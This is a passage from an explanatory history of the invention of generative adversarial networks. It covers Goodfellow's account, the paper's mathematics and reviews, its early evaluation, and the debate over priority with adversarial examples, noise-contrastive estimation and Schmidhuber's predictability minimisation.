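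Training therefore relies on samples. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Goodfellow describes two processes that run at the same time: a positive phase that makes the training images more likely, and a negative phase that draws samples from the model and makes them less likely. Drawing a sample requires a Markov chain, which starts with an arbitrary image and keeps changing it at random, guided by the model's probabilities, until the result is typical of the model.

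This can take many steps, and the chain may stay among similar images, such as 7s, and rarely reach other digits. Training also keeps changing the model, so the samples go out of date. Goodfellow says that deep Boltzmann machines worked well on MNIST, but that he and others in the lab could not keep sampling and training synchronised when they tried to generate colour photographs.

Bengio's group had recently developed generative stochastic networks, which could learn by backpropagation but still needed a Markov chain to produce samples. In insideHPC's *Heroes of Deep Learning*, an interview with Andrew Ng, Goodfellow says he had worked with the existing methods for most of his doctorate and wanted one that avoided all their disadvantages.

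### The farewell party

Goodfellow described the invention in detail to Peter Bauman, the editor in chief of Le Random, in Bauman's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (2025). He had handed in his thesis and was writing a textbook at his girlfriend's house, and he did not plan to submit a paper to NIPS that year. One evening he went to a farewell party in Montreal for himself and Razvan Pascanu, another student, who was leaving for DeepMind. The party was at a bar called Les 3 Brasseurs, according to MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018).

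Some of the other students asked him for programming advice. They wanted to train a generator by comparing the statistics of its images with those of real photographs. They would first compare the average brightness of the pixels, then the correlation between every pair of pixels, and then the product of every three. Pairs alone would do little to make the images realistic, but they hoped triplets would capture more of the structure.

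Goodfellow objected that there were too many triplets. He remembers the number for a 1,000-pixel image as about a million, but it is 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6, or about 166 million. At four bytes each, the products for one image would take up about 0.66 gigabytes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the products of its 4.8 billion triplets would take up about 19 gigabytes. The lab's graphics processors had about 1.5 gigabytes of memory, according to The Batch's 2020 interview *Ian Goodfellow*, and training handles many images at a time.

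He suggested that a second neural network, the discriminator, learn which features to compare. Its last hidden layer might provide a thousand features instead of the enormous list of triplets. As the discriminator learned to tell real photographs from generated ones, its features would come to reflect the differences between them.

Goodfellow told The Batch that he had earlier thought of using something like a discriminator to judge a speech synthesis contest. He dropped the plan because entrants could too easily have cheated by fitting their speech to that particular discriminator. At the bar, he realised that a discriminator could help a generator if it were part of the learning process.

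His friends replied that training one network was hard enough without training a second one in the inner loop. They were thinking of Boltzmann machines, in which the negative phase fell behind the rest of the model, and they expected the discriminator to fall behind the generator in the same way. Goodfellow considers this a fair objection. He thinks he might have rejected the idea himself if he had thought of it at lunchtime, before he had drunk anything.

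### One night's work

He tried it when he got home. He took a discriminator from the code for an earlier paper on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and turned a copy of it upside down to make a generator. The only new code he needed reversed the discriminator's learning signal and passed it back to the generator. He does not name the earlier paper, but it may have been *Maxout Networks* (2013), since the discriminators in the published GAN experiments used maxout units, which that paper introduced.

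Neural networks have dozens of settings, such as the number of layers and the size of each training step, and researchers often have to try many combinations. Goodfellow kept the best settings from the earlier paper, and the first run produced recognisable MNIST digits.

Goodfellow's accounts differ in minor ways. He told The Batch that training took tens of minutes, but later told Bauman that the digits took two minutes. He also recalls staying up for only an hour, whereas MIT Technology Review says he coded into the early hours. All of these accounts rely on his memory years later, but they agree about the bar, his friends' doubts and the success of the first run. The paper offers some support from the time, because Goodfellow and colleagues thank Les Trois Brasseurs "for stimulating our creativity".

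Bauman dates the party to 26 May. Goodfellow replied that this sounded correct and put the party about two weeks before the NIPS deadline. The call for papers from NIPS (2014) set the deadline at 6 June, eleven days after Bauman's date. Goodfellow still has the e-mail with the first digits in his outbox, so its date could establish when the party took place.

Goodfellow sent the digits to the lab and asked who wanted to write a paper with him. Seven people joined him as authors. Bing Xu trained the first GAN to generate faces, and Frédéric Bastien, who maintained the lab's software, quickly added a feature they needed. Goodfellow had the idea and wrote the first working program, but he describes the paper as very much a joint effort.

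### The game and the algorithm

Let *G*(*z*) be the sample that the generator makes from random noise *z*, and *D*(*x*) the discriminator's estimate of the probability that *x* is real. Goodfellow and colleagues define a single quantity, called the value function:

*V*(*D*, *G*) = average of log *D*(*x*) over real data + average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) over noise

The logarithms are natural. *V* is zero if the discriminator outputs 1 for every real example and 0 for every generated one, and negative otherwise. If it always outputs one half, *V* is 2 log ½, or about −1.39. The discriminator is trained to raise *V* and the generator to lower it, so this is a minimax game.

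Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw *m* real examples and *m* samples of noise, and pass the noise through the generator.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights to raise the average of log *D*(*x*) + log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) over these examples. Do steps 1 and 2 *k* times.
3. Draw *m* new samples of noise.
4. Adjust the generator's weights to lower the average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))).

The algorithm largely avoids the difficulty that worried Goodfellow's friends because it does not finish training the discriminator before each change to the generator. Doing so would take too long, and the discriminator would overfit a limited set of real examples. In all their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator once for each generator update (*k* = 1). The discriminator should stay close to its best response as long as the generator changes slowly.

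### A stronger signal for the generator

Early in training, the generator's samples clearly differ from the data, and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The quantity log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) is then almost flat, so its gradient is too small for the generator to learn much. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training the generator to maximise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead.

To see the difference, suppose the discriminator uses a sigmoid to convert a sample's score *s* into a probability *D*. The slope of log(1 − *D*) with respect to *s* is −*D*, and the slope of log *D* is 1 − *D*. The generator lowers the first or raises the second, so it pushes *s* upwards either way, but with different strength:

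| Discriminator's output for the sample | Strength with original objective | Strength with substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When the discriminator gives a sample a 1% chance of being real, the substitute objective gives the generator a gradient 99 times as large as the original objective does. Biggio and colleagues' attack on a neural network had also stalled where the sigmoid was nearly flat, until they added the density term. The GAN's substitute objective needs no extra term because its logarithm cancels the effect of the flat part of the sigmoid.

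With the substitute, however, the two networks no longer compete over a single quantity, so the game is not strictly minimax. Each has its own objective, as in Brückner and Scheffer's prediction games. Goodfellow and colleagues state that both versions have the same fixed point, but their proofs are for the original version.

### The best discriminator and the best generator

The proofs begin with a fixed generator and ask which discriminator would do best against it. Let *p*_data(*x*) be the probability of *x* in the real data and *p*_g(*x*) its probability among the generator's samples. The contribution of *x* to the value function is

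*p*_data(*x*) log *D*(*x*) + *p*_g(*x*) log(1 − *D*(*x*)).

If the discriminator can choose its output for each *x* separately, it can maximise each contribution separately. Setting the slope with respect to *D*(*x*) to zero gives

*p*_data(*x*)/*D*(*x*) = *p*_g(*x*)/(1 − *D*(*x*)),

and so the optimal discriminator is

*D*\*(*x*) = *p*_data(*x*) / (*p*_data(*x*) + *p*_g(*x*)).

This is the true probability that *x* is real, if real and generated items are equally common. For example, an input that the generator produces three times as often as it occurs in the data gets ¼.

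The next step is to find the generator that does best against this discriminator. Let *M* be the average of the two distributions, (*p*_data + *p*_g)/2. Then *D*\* = *p*_data/(2*M*) and 1 − *D*\* = *p*_g/(2*M*). Putting these into the value function, and taking the factors of 2 outside the logarithms, gives

*C*(*G*) = −log 4 + KL(*p*_data ‖ *M*) + KL(*p*_g ‖ *M*).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p* ‖ *q*), measures how much the distribution *p* differs from *q*. It is the average of log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) when *x* is drawn from *p*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. *C*(*G*) therefore reaches its minimum, −log 4, only when both distributions equal their average, so that the generator's distribution matches the data's exactly. The discriminator then outputs one half for every input.

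### An example with two outcomes

Suppose the data consist of only two outcomes, each with probability 0.5, and the generator produces the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The best discriminator outputs 0.5/1.4 = 0.357 for the first outcome and 0.5/0.6 = 0.833 for the second. The value is

0.5 log 0.357 + 0.5 log 0.833 + 0.9 log 0.643 + 0.1 log 0.167 ≈ −1.18,

which is above the minimum of −1.39. The higher output for the second outcome indicates to the generator that it should produce that outcome more often. The table shows what happens if it does, assuming that the discriminator becomes optimal again after each change.

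| Generator's probabilities | Best discriminator's outputs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.357, 0.833 | −1.18 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.385, 0.714 | −1.28 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.39 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0.333 | −0.95 |

A small move towards the second outcome helps the generator. The last row shows what can happen if the generator trains for too long against an unchanged discriminator. As long as the discriminator's outputs stay at 0.357 and 0.833, the generator does best by producing only the second outcome. Once the discriminator adapts, the generator is worse off than it was at the start. If it again trains for too long, it will switch entirely to the first outcome, much as the spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation kept abandoning innocent words and going back to them.

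Goodfellow and colleagues warn that the generator can turn too many different noise inputs into the same sample, so that its output loses the variety of the data. They call this "the Helvetica scenario", though researchers now usually call it mode collapse. The two networks have to stay synchronized, like the two phases of a Boltzmann machine.

### What the proof leaves out

The result about the minimum identifies the best possible generator but does not show that training will find it. Goodfellow and colleagues give a second argument for that, assuming that both networks have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and that each update to the generator's distribution, *p*_g, improves *C*(*G*). For any fixed discriminator, the value is a convex function of *p*_g. Taking the maximum over all discriminators preserves convexity, so any local minimum of *C*(*G*)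 is also a global minimum, and small enough downhill updates to *p*_g converge to it.

In the anonymous reviews that NIPS published, one reviewer objected that the argument assumes training can adjust the generator's distribution directly, when it adjusts a network's weights. The value need not be convex in the weights, however large the network. The reviewer added that even a search over distributions requires a space with no restrictions that could break the convexity, and concluded that the result "says nothing about realistic situations".

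Another reviewer asked whether it was enough for each update to improve the criterion, since the improvements might shrink so quickly that training never reached the optimum. This is a sound objection to the wording. In the example with two outcomes, an endless series of improvements of 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on would add up to only 0.1, so the value would never fall below −1.28.

In their reply, Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that the proof concerns functions and not weights. They said the proof was meant to show that the training criterion is sensible, because its optimum is the data distribution. Statisticians defend other training criteria in the same way, even though the search for good weights may get stuck. Goodfellow and colleagues answered the question about shrinking improvements with standard conditions on step size. If the gradient is exact, the steps only need to stay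 below a limit that depends on the curvature. If the gradient comes from random batches, the steps can shrink in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps taken.

Goodfellow and colleagues added the first reviewer's point to the paper. In the June version, they had written only that a network's weights introduce "multiple critical points", places where the gradient is zero. In the conference version, they wrote that "the proofs do not apply" to real networks, and relied on such networks' usually good performance in practice.

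Goodfellow discussed a further difficulty on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The discriminator sees only a finite set of photographs, not their true distribution, so a generator that could win the game outright would do so by memorising that set. Generative models in general have this problem, since a model that maximises the probability of its training examples should produce only those examples. Goodfellow mentioned a paper by a former intern, Vaishnavh Nagarajan, which argues that memorising would be hard for a GAN's generator. But this does not explain why the generator's new images look convincing, and Goodfellow said he had no good answer to that. He also couldn't identify a single reason why GANs worked for photographs when deep Boltzmann machines did not.

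### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues trained GANs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the Toronto Face Database, a collection of small greyscale portraits. A GAN doesn't provide a formula for the probability of an image, so they could not directly calculate how probable the generator made real test images. They used a Parzen window estimate instead. This places a small bell-shaped bump on each of *n* generated samples *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ and averages the bumps:

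*p̂*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *N*(*x*; *sᵢ*, *σ*²)

*N* is the normal distribution centred on *sᵢ*, and *σ* sets its width. The researchers chose *σ* on separate validation images and then averaged log *p̂*(*x*) over the test images. A model scores well if its samples fall close to real images and cover all their varieties. The scores can be positive because *p̂* is a density, which can exceed 1.

| Model | MNIST | Toronto Face Database |
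|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 ± 2 | 1909 ± 66 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | 2110 ± 50 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 ± 1.1 | 1890 ± 29 |
| GAN | 225 ± 2 | 2057 ± 26 |

The GAN had the highest score on MNIST. On faces, the stacked contractive autoencoder scored 53 higher than the GAN, but the standard errors of 50 and 26 are too large to tell which was better. The GAN's lead on MNIST is several standard errors, but those errors reflect only variation among test images, not error in the scoring method.

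The method was the weaker part of the evidence. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the estimate had fairly high variance and worked poorly in high-dimensional spaces, but was the best they knew of. The method may also have favoured GANs. *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models*, a 2013 paper on such estimates, notes that they tend to be too low for a model whose sampling procedure moves slowly between different kinds of output. The three rival models drew samples using Markov chains, whereas a GAN's samples are independent. Slow sampling is a real drawback, so penalising it isn't entirely unfair, but it means the scores measure more than how well each model learned the data.

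Later work criticized the Parzen estimate more strongly. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) tested it on a simple distribution fitted to 6-by-6-pixel patches of CIFAR-10 images, for which the correct value was known. Getting close to that value would have taken an infeasible number of samples. Other researchers had found that Parzen estimates could rank models in a different order from other measures. It was also easy to get a high score by repeatedly drawing from a fixed set of typical points, without producing anything new. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) reports that annealed importance sampling, a slower method that approaches the model's distribution through a series of intermediate ones, is about a hundred times as accurate. The MNIST score is therefore weak evidence that GANs were better than competing models in 2014.

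The generated images were mixed too. Goodfellow and colleagues showed random samples next to the closest training images, as evidence that the generator had not memorised them. They claimed only that the samples were "at least competitive" with those of the better existing models. The digits and faces were recognisable, but Goodfellow told The Batch that the faces did not impress him much, because even very simple methods did well on centred faces looking straight at the camera. The CIFAR-10 samples, which he called "an exciting, new kind of crap", contained no recognisable objects but excited the lab because they failed in an unfamiliar way.

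The three reviewers disagreed about whether this was enough. One recommended acceptance, although the theory seemed primitive and the experiments basic. Another called the GAN an interesting step towards fast generative models but wanted results on more realistic data. The third, who compared it with an older method called predictability minimisation, thought the paper might not be ready and suggested a later conference. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that recent papers on generative models had used similar datasets, and that their own also used CIFAR-10. NIPS accepted the paper.

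GANs took about another year to produce good photographs. In 2015 Emily Denton, Soumith Chintala and colleagues at Facebook introduced LAPGAN, which starts with a small image and enlarges it in stages. That November Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Chintala released DCGAN, which generated realistic faces with a single generator. Goodfellow told Bauman that this was when interest took off. In 2024 NeurIPS, as NIPS is now called, gave the 2014 paper a Test of Time award. By then the paper had more than 85,000 citations (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*).

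## Whether adversarial examples led to generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow co-authored the paper that introduced adversarial examples, so he could have drawn on them when he invented GANs. The evidence on whether he did comes from what he and his co-authors wrote in 2014, what he has said since, and how other people arrived at similar ideas.

### The two versions of the paper

Goodfellow and his co-authors released the GAN paper on 10 June 2014 and revised it for the NIPS conference that December. They kept the algorithm, the main proofs and the test scores the same but rewrote almost all of the section on related work.

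In June, Goodfellow and colleagues compared GANs only with other generative models. They discussed Boltzmann machines and similar models, training methods that avoid calculating *Z*, and networks that learn to produce samples directly. Their 31 references include three 2013 papers with Goodfellow as first author, but not the paper he had written with Szegedy. They also cited no work on attacks against spam filters or malware detectors.

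For the conference, Goodfellow and colleagues added a paragraph citing Szegedy's paper, because people had sometimes confused GANs with adversarial examples. They wrote that adversarial examples show that a network can confidently recognise a class in an image that has none of the features a person would associate with it. The photographs that AlexNet labelled "ostrich", for instance, looked nothing like ostriches. A generator might likewise learn to fool the discriminator without making its samples any more realistic, so Goodfellow and colleagues warned that GAN training "could be inefficient". Researchers later tested this concern. The conference paper still cited no security research, such as Brückner and Scheffer's work on prediction games.

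The reviewers did not prompt the new paragraph. The reviews and reply that NIPS published cover convergence, datasets and missing citations, and nobody in them brings up adversarial examples. In the reply, Goodfellow and his co-authors say that many researchers had written to ask for citations. They were evidently hearing from readers of the June version, some of whom may have been the ones who confused the two ideas.

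The omission in June is only weak evidence against an influence. The authors wrote the paper in about two weeks and may have had no time to think about anything beyond generative models. The conference version is better evidence because by then they had considered how adversarial examples relate to GANs. They described the relationship as a difference and a possible difficulty, and did not suggest that one idea had come from the other. Elsewhere in the same section they were fairly open about what they had known. They called one older method similar in spirit to theirs, and said that while developing GANs they had not known that two other groups had already worked out more general rules for backpropagating through random sampling. Still, authors have an interest in presenting a method as new, so their not mentioning an influence does not prove there was none.

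### The case for an influence

The timing suggests a link, since Goodfellow had the idea for GANs only a month after Szegedy and colleagues' paper appeared at ICLR. The key operation is also the same. Goodfellow told Bauman that the new code for the first GAN had to "flip the learning signal around and follow it backwards". An attack on a classifier does this too, but follows the signal back only as far as the pixels.

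Szegedy and colleagues also trained a classifier on a changing pool of adversarial examples, which is closer to a GAN than a single attack is. Someone who replaced the search over pixels with a generator, and trained the classifier to label the results as fake, would have most of a GAN. However, Szegedy and colleagues gave each altered image its original label, and used the images only to try to make the classifier more accurate. They didn't need to learn how to make realistic images, since each one was a real image with a slight change.

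Goodfellow coined "adversarial examples" for the paper of December 2013, and six months later he and his co-authors called their new method "adversarial nets". The first name probably influenced the second, although "adversarial" was already a familiar word at NIPS.

The word "adversary" refers to different parties in the two papers. In work on adversarial examples, the adversary is whoever makes the input that fools the classifier. In a GAN the generator does this, so a writer who had started from adversarial examples would naturally call the generator the adversary. In both versions of their introduction, Goodfellow and colleagues instead call the discriminator the generative model's adversary. They were looking at the contest from the generator's side, as people who wanted to build a generative model would.

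### The case against

Goodfellow has often told the story of how he invented GANs, and he always starts with generative models. The NIPS tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Goodfellow, 2016) begins with the reasons for studying generative models, and its outline has no item on adversarial examples. He also started with generative models in an interview with Andrew Ng the following year. When Ng later asked about adversarial examples, Goodfellow described them as the beginning of a new field of machine learning security and did not connect them with GANs.

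Goodfellow kept the subjects apart again in 2019, on the Lex Fridman Podcast. When Fridman asked what other games neural networks could play with each other, Goodfellow mentioned the contest between people who attack a system and people who defend it. He saw a similarity between the two subjects by then, but he was not discussing the origin of GANs. In 2025 he told Bauman that everyone involved had worked on neural networks and generative modelling for years, and that ideas already in their heads "clicked in place on this night". The published text of that interview mentions adversarial examples only in the note on his career.

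These accounts are not independent, since they all come from one man's memory, and he never says in them that adversarial examples had no influence. He may also have used the idea without noticing where it came from. But his story explains each part of a GAN, from the generator his friends had in mind to the classifier code he reused, and he would not have needed to know that a slight change can fool a classifier.

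Goodfellow also did not need adversarial examples to learn how to send a signal back through a network into its input. Researchers had been doing this since 1986, and two of the GAN paper's authors had done it in 2009. In June 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues placed GANs alongside recent work that trained "a generative machine by back-propagating into it". Their examples were generative stochastic networks, from their own laboratory, and the variational autoencoder, which other researchers had introduced a few months earlier.

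The findings of Szegedy and colleagues also gave a reason to expect GANs to fail. If a network can classify an image that looks nothing like an ostrich as an ostrich, a discriminator might accept meaningless images as photographs. Fridman said he would similarly have doubted that the results would look reasonable, though he could believe that the two networks would train. Goodfellow replied that his friends had doubted only whether the two networks would stay synchronized. Anyone at the bar who was thinking about adversarial examples could have made the obvious objection that the generator would learn to produce them, but Goodfellow does not recall anyone raising it.

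### Similar ideas without adversarial examples

Several people came up with something like a GAN without any known help from adversarial examples. The clearest case is Olli Niemitalo, who described the idea on his blog in 2010, before Szegedy had found his first examples. Niemitalo wrote on Stack Exchange that he was not a neural network researcher and had no connections in the field.

Niemitalo wanted to restore missing parts of an image, such as a patch of grass under a smudge. A network could learn to do this by minimising the squared difference between its pixels and the real ones, but it would produce a patch of flat colour. Suppose a pixel in the grass is equally likely to have brightness 0.2 or 0.8. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.5, a brightness the pixel never has. Niemitalo therefore proposed training a classifier alongside the generator. The classifier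 would receive both original and generated patches, along with the surrounding image, and classify each patch as original or generated. The generator would be trained to produce patches that the classifier labelled as original. He hoped that both networks would start out simple and improve together.

He had been considering similar ideas for years. In an online chat in January 2006, he suggested developing a "listener" that would learn to detect artificial high frequencies in a recording and a "creator" that would try to avoid detection. An expert who heard about the plan a few years later said it was not worth training two networks when one could do the job. Goodfellow's friends later made a similar objection.

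Niemitalo's generator had no source of noise, so it would always fill the same gap in the same way. He now considers it closest to a conditional GAN, whose generator receives information about the required output. He never built his generator or analysed it mathematically. When he saw one of Goodfellow's tutorials on YouTube in May 2017, he was delighted and thought Goodfellow had done the hard work of making the idea succeed. He does not believe Goodfellow knew about his post, because their methods differ and his blog contained nothing else about machine learning.

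Wei Li, Melvin Gauci and Roderich Groß, at the University of Sheffield, used a similar contest in 2013 to learn how an animal behaves. They evolved two populations of programs in a computer simulation. One population imitated the animal, and the other, the classifiers, observed a subject and judged whether it was the animal or an imitation. Classifiers that judged correctly survived, and so did imitators that fooled them. The classifiers could also change the subject's surroundings to see how it reacted. *Intelligence is not Artificial* calls the method by its later name, Turing Learning, and describes GANs as working in a similar way. But GANs and attacks on classifiers both use the classifier's gradient, and this method doesn't. It makes random changes to the programs and keeps the ones that work.

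A third group was working on a closely related idea when the GAN paper appeared. Their method, domain-adversarial learning, helps a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as clean photographs, work on another, such as blurred phone pictures. One network extracts features from the images, and a second tries to tell from these features which collection an image came from. The first learns to make this impossible while keeping the features useful for classification. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Goodfellow said he knew that these researchers had the idea before the GAN paper came out. This is good evidence because he had nothing to gain from saying so.

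If people who wanted to restore images, imitate animals and adapt classifiers all thought of training something to fool a classifier, the idea did not depend on adversarial examples. Adversarial examples may still have influenced Goodfellow, but their resemblance to generative adversarial networks is then much weaker evidence that they did.

### Using a classifier to train a generative model

Statisticians and computer vision researchers had already used classifiers to fit generative models. In noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, the user mixes real data with artificial noise from a known distribution, *p*_noise. The generative model assigns each input *x* a probability *p*_model(*x*), and this gives a classifier without any need for a second network:

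*D*(*x*) = *p*_model(*x*) / (*p*_model(*x*) + *p*_noise(*x*))

Training adjusts the model until this formula separates data from noise as accurately as possible, which happens when *p*_model equals the distribution of the data. The best discriminator in a GAN has the same form. In noise-contrastive estimation, however, the model is part of the classifier and the noise distribution stays fixed, whereas in a GAN the discriminator is a separate network that separates data from the model's samples.

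In June, Goodfellow and colleagues made the criticism that fixed noise eventually becomes too easy to reject. A model of handwritten digits that had learned only that the corners are usually black could already recognise most random patterns as noise, so further training would teach it little about the digits themselves. For the conference, they pointed out that a user can produce a series of better models by using each trained model as the source of noise for the next, which they described as an informal version of the competition in a GAN.

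In 2007 Zhuowen Tu had used such a series in computer vision. His method draws samples from the current model, trains a classifier to separate them from the data, and then corrects the model using the classifier's output *D*(*x*):

new *p*(*x*) ∝ old *p*(*x*) × *D*(*x*) / (1 − *D*(*x*))

This works because, for an ideal classifier, the ratio *D*/(1 − *D*) equals the probability of *x* in the data divided by its probability in the model. In the earlier example with two outcomes, each outcome had a probability of 0.5 in the data, the model's probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, and the ideal classifier's outputs were 0.357 and 0.833. The ratios are therefore 0.556 and 5. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.556 and 0.1 by 5 gives 0.5 in both cases, so one step corrects the model completely.

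A real classifier makes mistakes, so the method needs many rounds, and every round adds another classifier to the model. Sampling from the result requires a Markov chain, which Goodfellow wanted to avoid. According to the conference version of the GAN paper, methods based on ratios of probabilities are intractable for deep generative models. A GAN avoids these problems by using the classifier's gradient to train a generator that produces a sample in one pass.

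Noise-contrastive estimation has the best-documented connection with GANs of all the candidate sources. Goodfellow and colleagues cited it in June and noted that it too uses a classification task to fit a generative model. In a statement of March 2017 that a user copied to Stack Exchange, Goodfellow named it as one of two methods that really were related to GANs. The other was self-supervised boosting, an earlier method in which each new feature of a model learns to separate data from the model's own samples. He did not mention adversarial examples. The citation and the statement show that Goodfellow and colleagues knew about noise-contrastive estimation and saw the resemblance, but not that Goodfellow was thinking of it in the bar. Tu's work is even closer to a GAN in one respect, because its classifier is always given samples from the current model, but Goodfellow and colleagues did not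 cite it until the conference version, and nothing else connects it with the invention.

### "Inverse PM"

The longest dispute concerns work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a researcher at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA. An anonymous NIPS reviewer asked how GANs were related to Schmidhuber's predictability minimisation (PM) and whether "inverse PM" might be a better name. Goodfellow has since identified the reviewer as Schmidhuber.

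Schmidhuber introduced PM in a 1991 report and a 1992 journal article. In PM, a network called the encoder turns each input into a code, a short list of numbers. The goal is to make the numbers statistically independent, so that none of them repeats information in the others. For each number in the code, a predictor estimates its value from the other numbers. The predictors learn to reduce their errors, and the encoder learns to increase them.

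Suppose every input has two unrelated features, each present half the time, and the code consists of two numbers, each 0 or 1. If both numbers encode the first feature, the predictors can copy one from the other and make no errors. If the second number encodes the second feature instead, a predictor can do no better than guess 0.5, and its squared error rises to 0.25. The encoder therefore does better by encoding both features. A constant code would also do badly, because it is perfectly predictable.

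As the reviewer noted, predictability minimization (PM) learns to turn complicated data into independent numbers, while a GAN learns to turn independent random numbers into complicated data. This difference explains the suggested name.

For the conference, Goodfellow and colleagues called PM the most relevant earlier work on competing networks, but listed three differences:

- Competition is the only thing that trains a GAN. In PM it is an additional term that encourages independence while the network does some other task.
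- In PM, one network tries to make a single number similar to another network's output, and the other tries to make it different. In a GAN, one network produces a large set of values, such as an image, and the other receives it as input.
- A GAN is a minimax game. PM is an ordinary optimisation problem, in which training lowers a single objective.

Whether the claim about the role of competition is true seems to depend on the version of PM. The 1991 abstract, as quoted by a Stack Exchange user, presents the opposing forces as the whole principle and mentions no other task. But the same user quotes a passage about an objective that also rewards the network for being able to reconstruct its input, and in that version competition is only part of the training.

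The claim about inputs is less clear-cut than it looks, because PM's predictors also receive most of the encoder's output as input. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, points out that the encoder can learn by backpropagation through the predictors, as a generator learns through a discriminator. However, the encoder's output is a code, and PM was not designed to produce new images.

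Schmidhuber has the better argument about the minimax game. In PM, the encoder raises the same error that the predictors lower, which is what minimax means. Goodfellow and his co-authors had also described PM differently in their reply to the reviewers, where they said that each of its networks had its own objective. The distinction was a weak one for them to rely on, because a GAN is no longer a minimax game when its generator uses the substitute objective they recommend.

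According to the question on Stack Exchange, there was some debate about the argument during Goodfellow's tutorial at NIPS in 2016. Goodfellow wrote the following March that he saw no significant connection between PM and GANs. He had asked the conference's organisers whether a committee could judge if his paper treated Schmidhuber unfairly, and they told him no such procedure existed. He also wrote that he and Schmidhuber intended to publish a joint paper on the similarities and differences, if they could agree on what these were. Readers of the site were still waiting for it in July 2017, and Schmidhuber released his own paper in June 2019.

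### Artificial curiosity

In that paper, Schmidhuber made the broader claim that GANs are a special case of artificial curiosity, a method he had described in 1990 for encouraging a program to explore. A controller network chooses an action, and a second network, the world model, predicts its effect. The world model learns to reduce its prediction errors. The controller's reward is the size of those errors, so it learns to choose actions whose effects the world model cannot yet predict. Once the world model can predict an action's effects, that action earns little reward, and the controller moves on to others.

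To turn this into a GAN, Schmidhuber imagines the following arrangement:

1. The controller receives no information from its surroundings. It uses internal randomness to produce a pattern, such as an image.
2. In a fixed fraction of cases, a real pattern from a training set replaces the controller's pattern.
3. The environment returns 1 if the pattern belongs to the training set and 0 if it does not.
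4. The world model looks at the pattern and predicts this answer.
5. The world model learns to reduce its error, and the controller learns to increase it.

The world model is now a discriminator and the controller is a generator. Suppose the world model gives one of the controller's images a value of 0.2 when the right answer is 0, so the squared error is 0.04. If the controller changes the image so that the value rises to 0.6, the error rises to 0.36, and the controller is rewarded for making the image look more real. Schmidhuber's 1990 controller could already use random units and learn by backpropagation through the world model.

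The match is close but not exact. A GAN's discriminator learns to predict whether a pattern came from the generator, whereas Schmidhuber's environment reports whether the pattern is in the training set. This difference hardly matters for photographs, because a generator will almost never reproduce a training image exactly. It does matter in the example with two outcomes, because both occur in the data. The environment would always return 1, the world model would learn to predict 1, and the controller would get no signal to correct its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A GAN's discriminator would detect that the generator produced the first outcome too often. Schmidhuber could fix this by having the environment report where each pattern came from, but only someone designing a GAN would think of doing that.

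The two methods also have different aims. A curious controller should move on from whatever it has explored, while a GAN's generator should stop changing once its samples match the data. In 1991, Schmidhuber noticed that a controller rewarded for the world model's errors might watch random noise on a television forever, so he rewarded it for the model's improvement instead. In an ideal GAN, the generator reaches its goal when the discriminator can only guess and can no longer improve. A controller with the 1991 reward would earn nothing at that point. Schmidhuber says it is not obvious that rewarding improvement would be useful for GANs.

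Schmidhuber's claim is best understood as one about the generality of his earlier work. He published a framework in 1990 that, with a suitable environment, comes very close to a GAN, and long before 2014 he had trained two networks against each other, with one minimizing the same error that the other maximized. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a specific method for learning a distribution from examples, showed that its ideal solution is the distribution of the data, and used it to produce images. The disagreement about who invented GANs is largely about which of these contributions counts as the invention.

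Schmidhuber still makes the claim. *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier's review of Schmidhuber's work with figures from January 2026, dates the first peer-reviewed paper on a GAN-style system to 31 August 1991 and traces it to his 1990 technical report. The European Commission's short biography, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, credits him with introducing the principles of GANs in 1990 and 1991. The biography shows that the claim has spread but adds no evidence for it.

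### Which links have evidence behind them

Even if Schmidhuber or Niemitalo had the idea first, Goodfellow may not have got it from them. The table shows when the GAN paper first cited each possible influence and how strong the evidence is that it contributed to the invention of GANs.

| Earlier work | First cited | Evidence of a contribution to GANs |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial curiosity, 1990 | In neither version | Unsupported |
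| Predictability minimisation, 1991–92 | Conference version, after the review | Unsupported |
| Tu's method, 2007 | Conference version | Unsupported |
| Noise-contrastive estimation, 2010 | June version | Plausible: the authors knew it and noted the resemblance |
| Niemitalo's blog post, 2010 | In neither version | Unsupported, and Niemitalo himself doubts it |
| Coevolution of models and classifiers, 2013 | In neither version | Unsupported |
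| Adversarial examples, 2013 | Conference version, as a different idea | Plausible for the name, unsupported for the method |

Goodfellow certainly knew about adversarial examples, which sets them apart from most of the other candidates. The shared author and the shared use of input gradients are documented, but the claim that adversarial examples influenced the method is a guess. A note or e-mail from May or early June 2014 that connected the two ideas would change this assessment. The e-mail in which Goodfellow sent the first digits to his laboratory would be a good place to look.

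## The fast gradient attack and fooling images, December 2014

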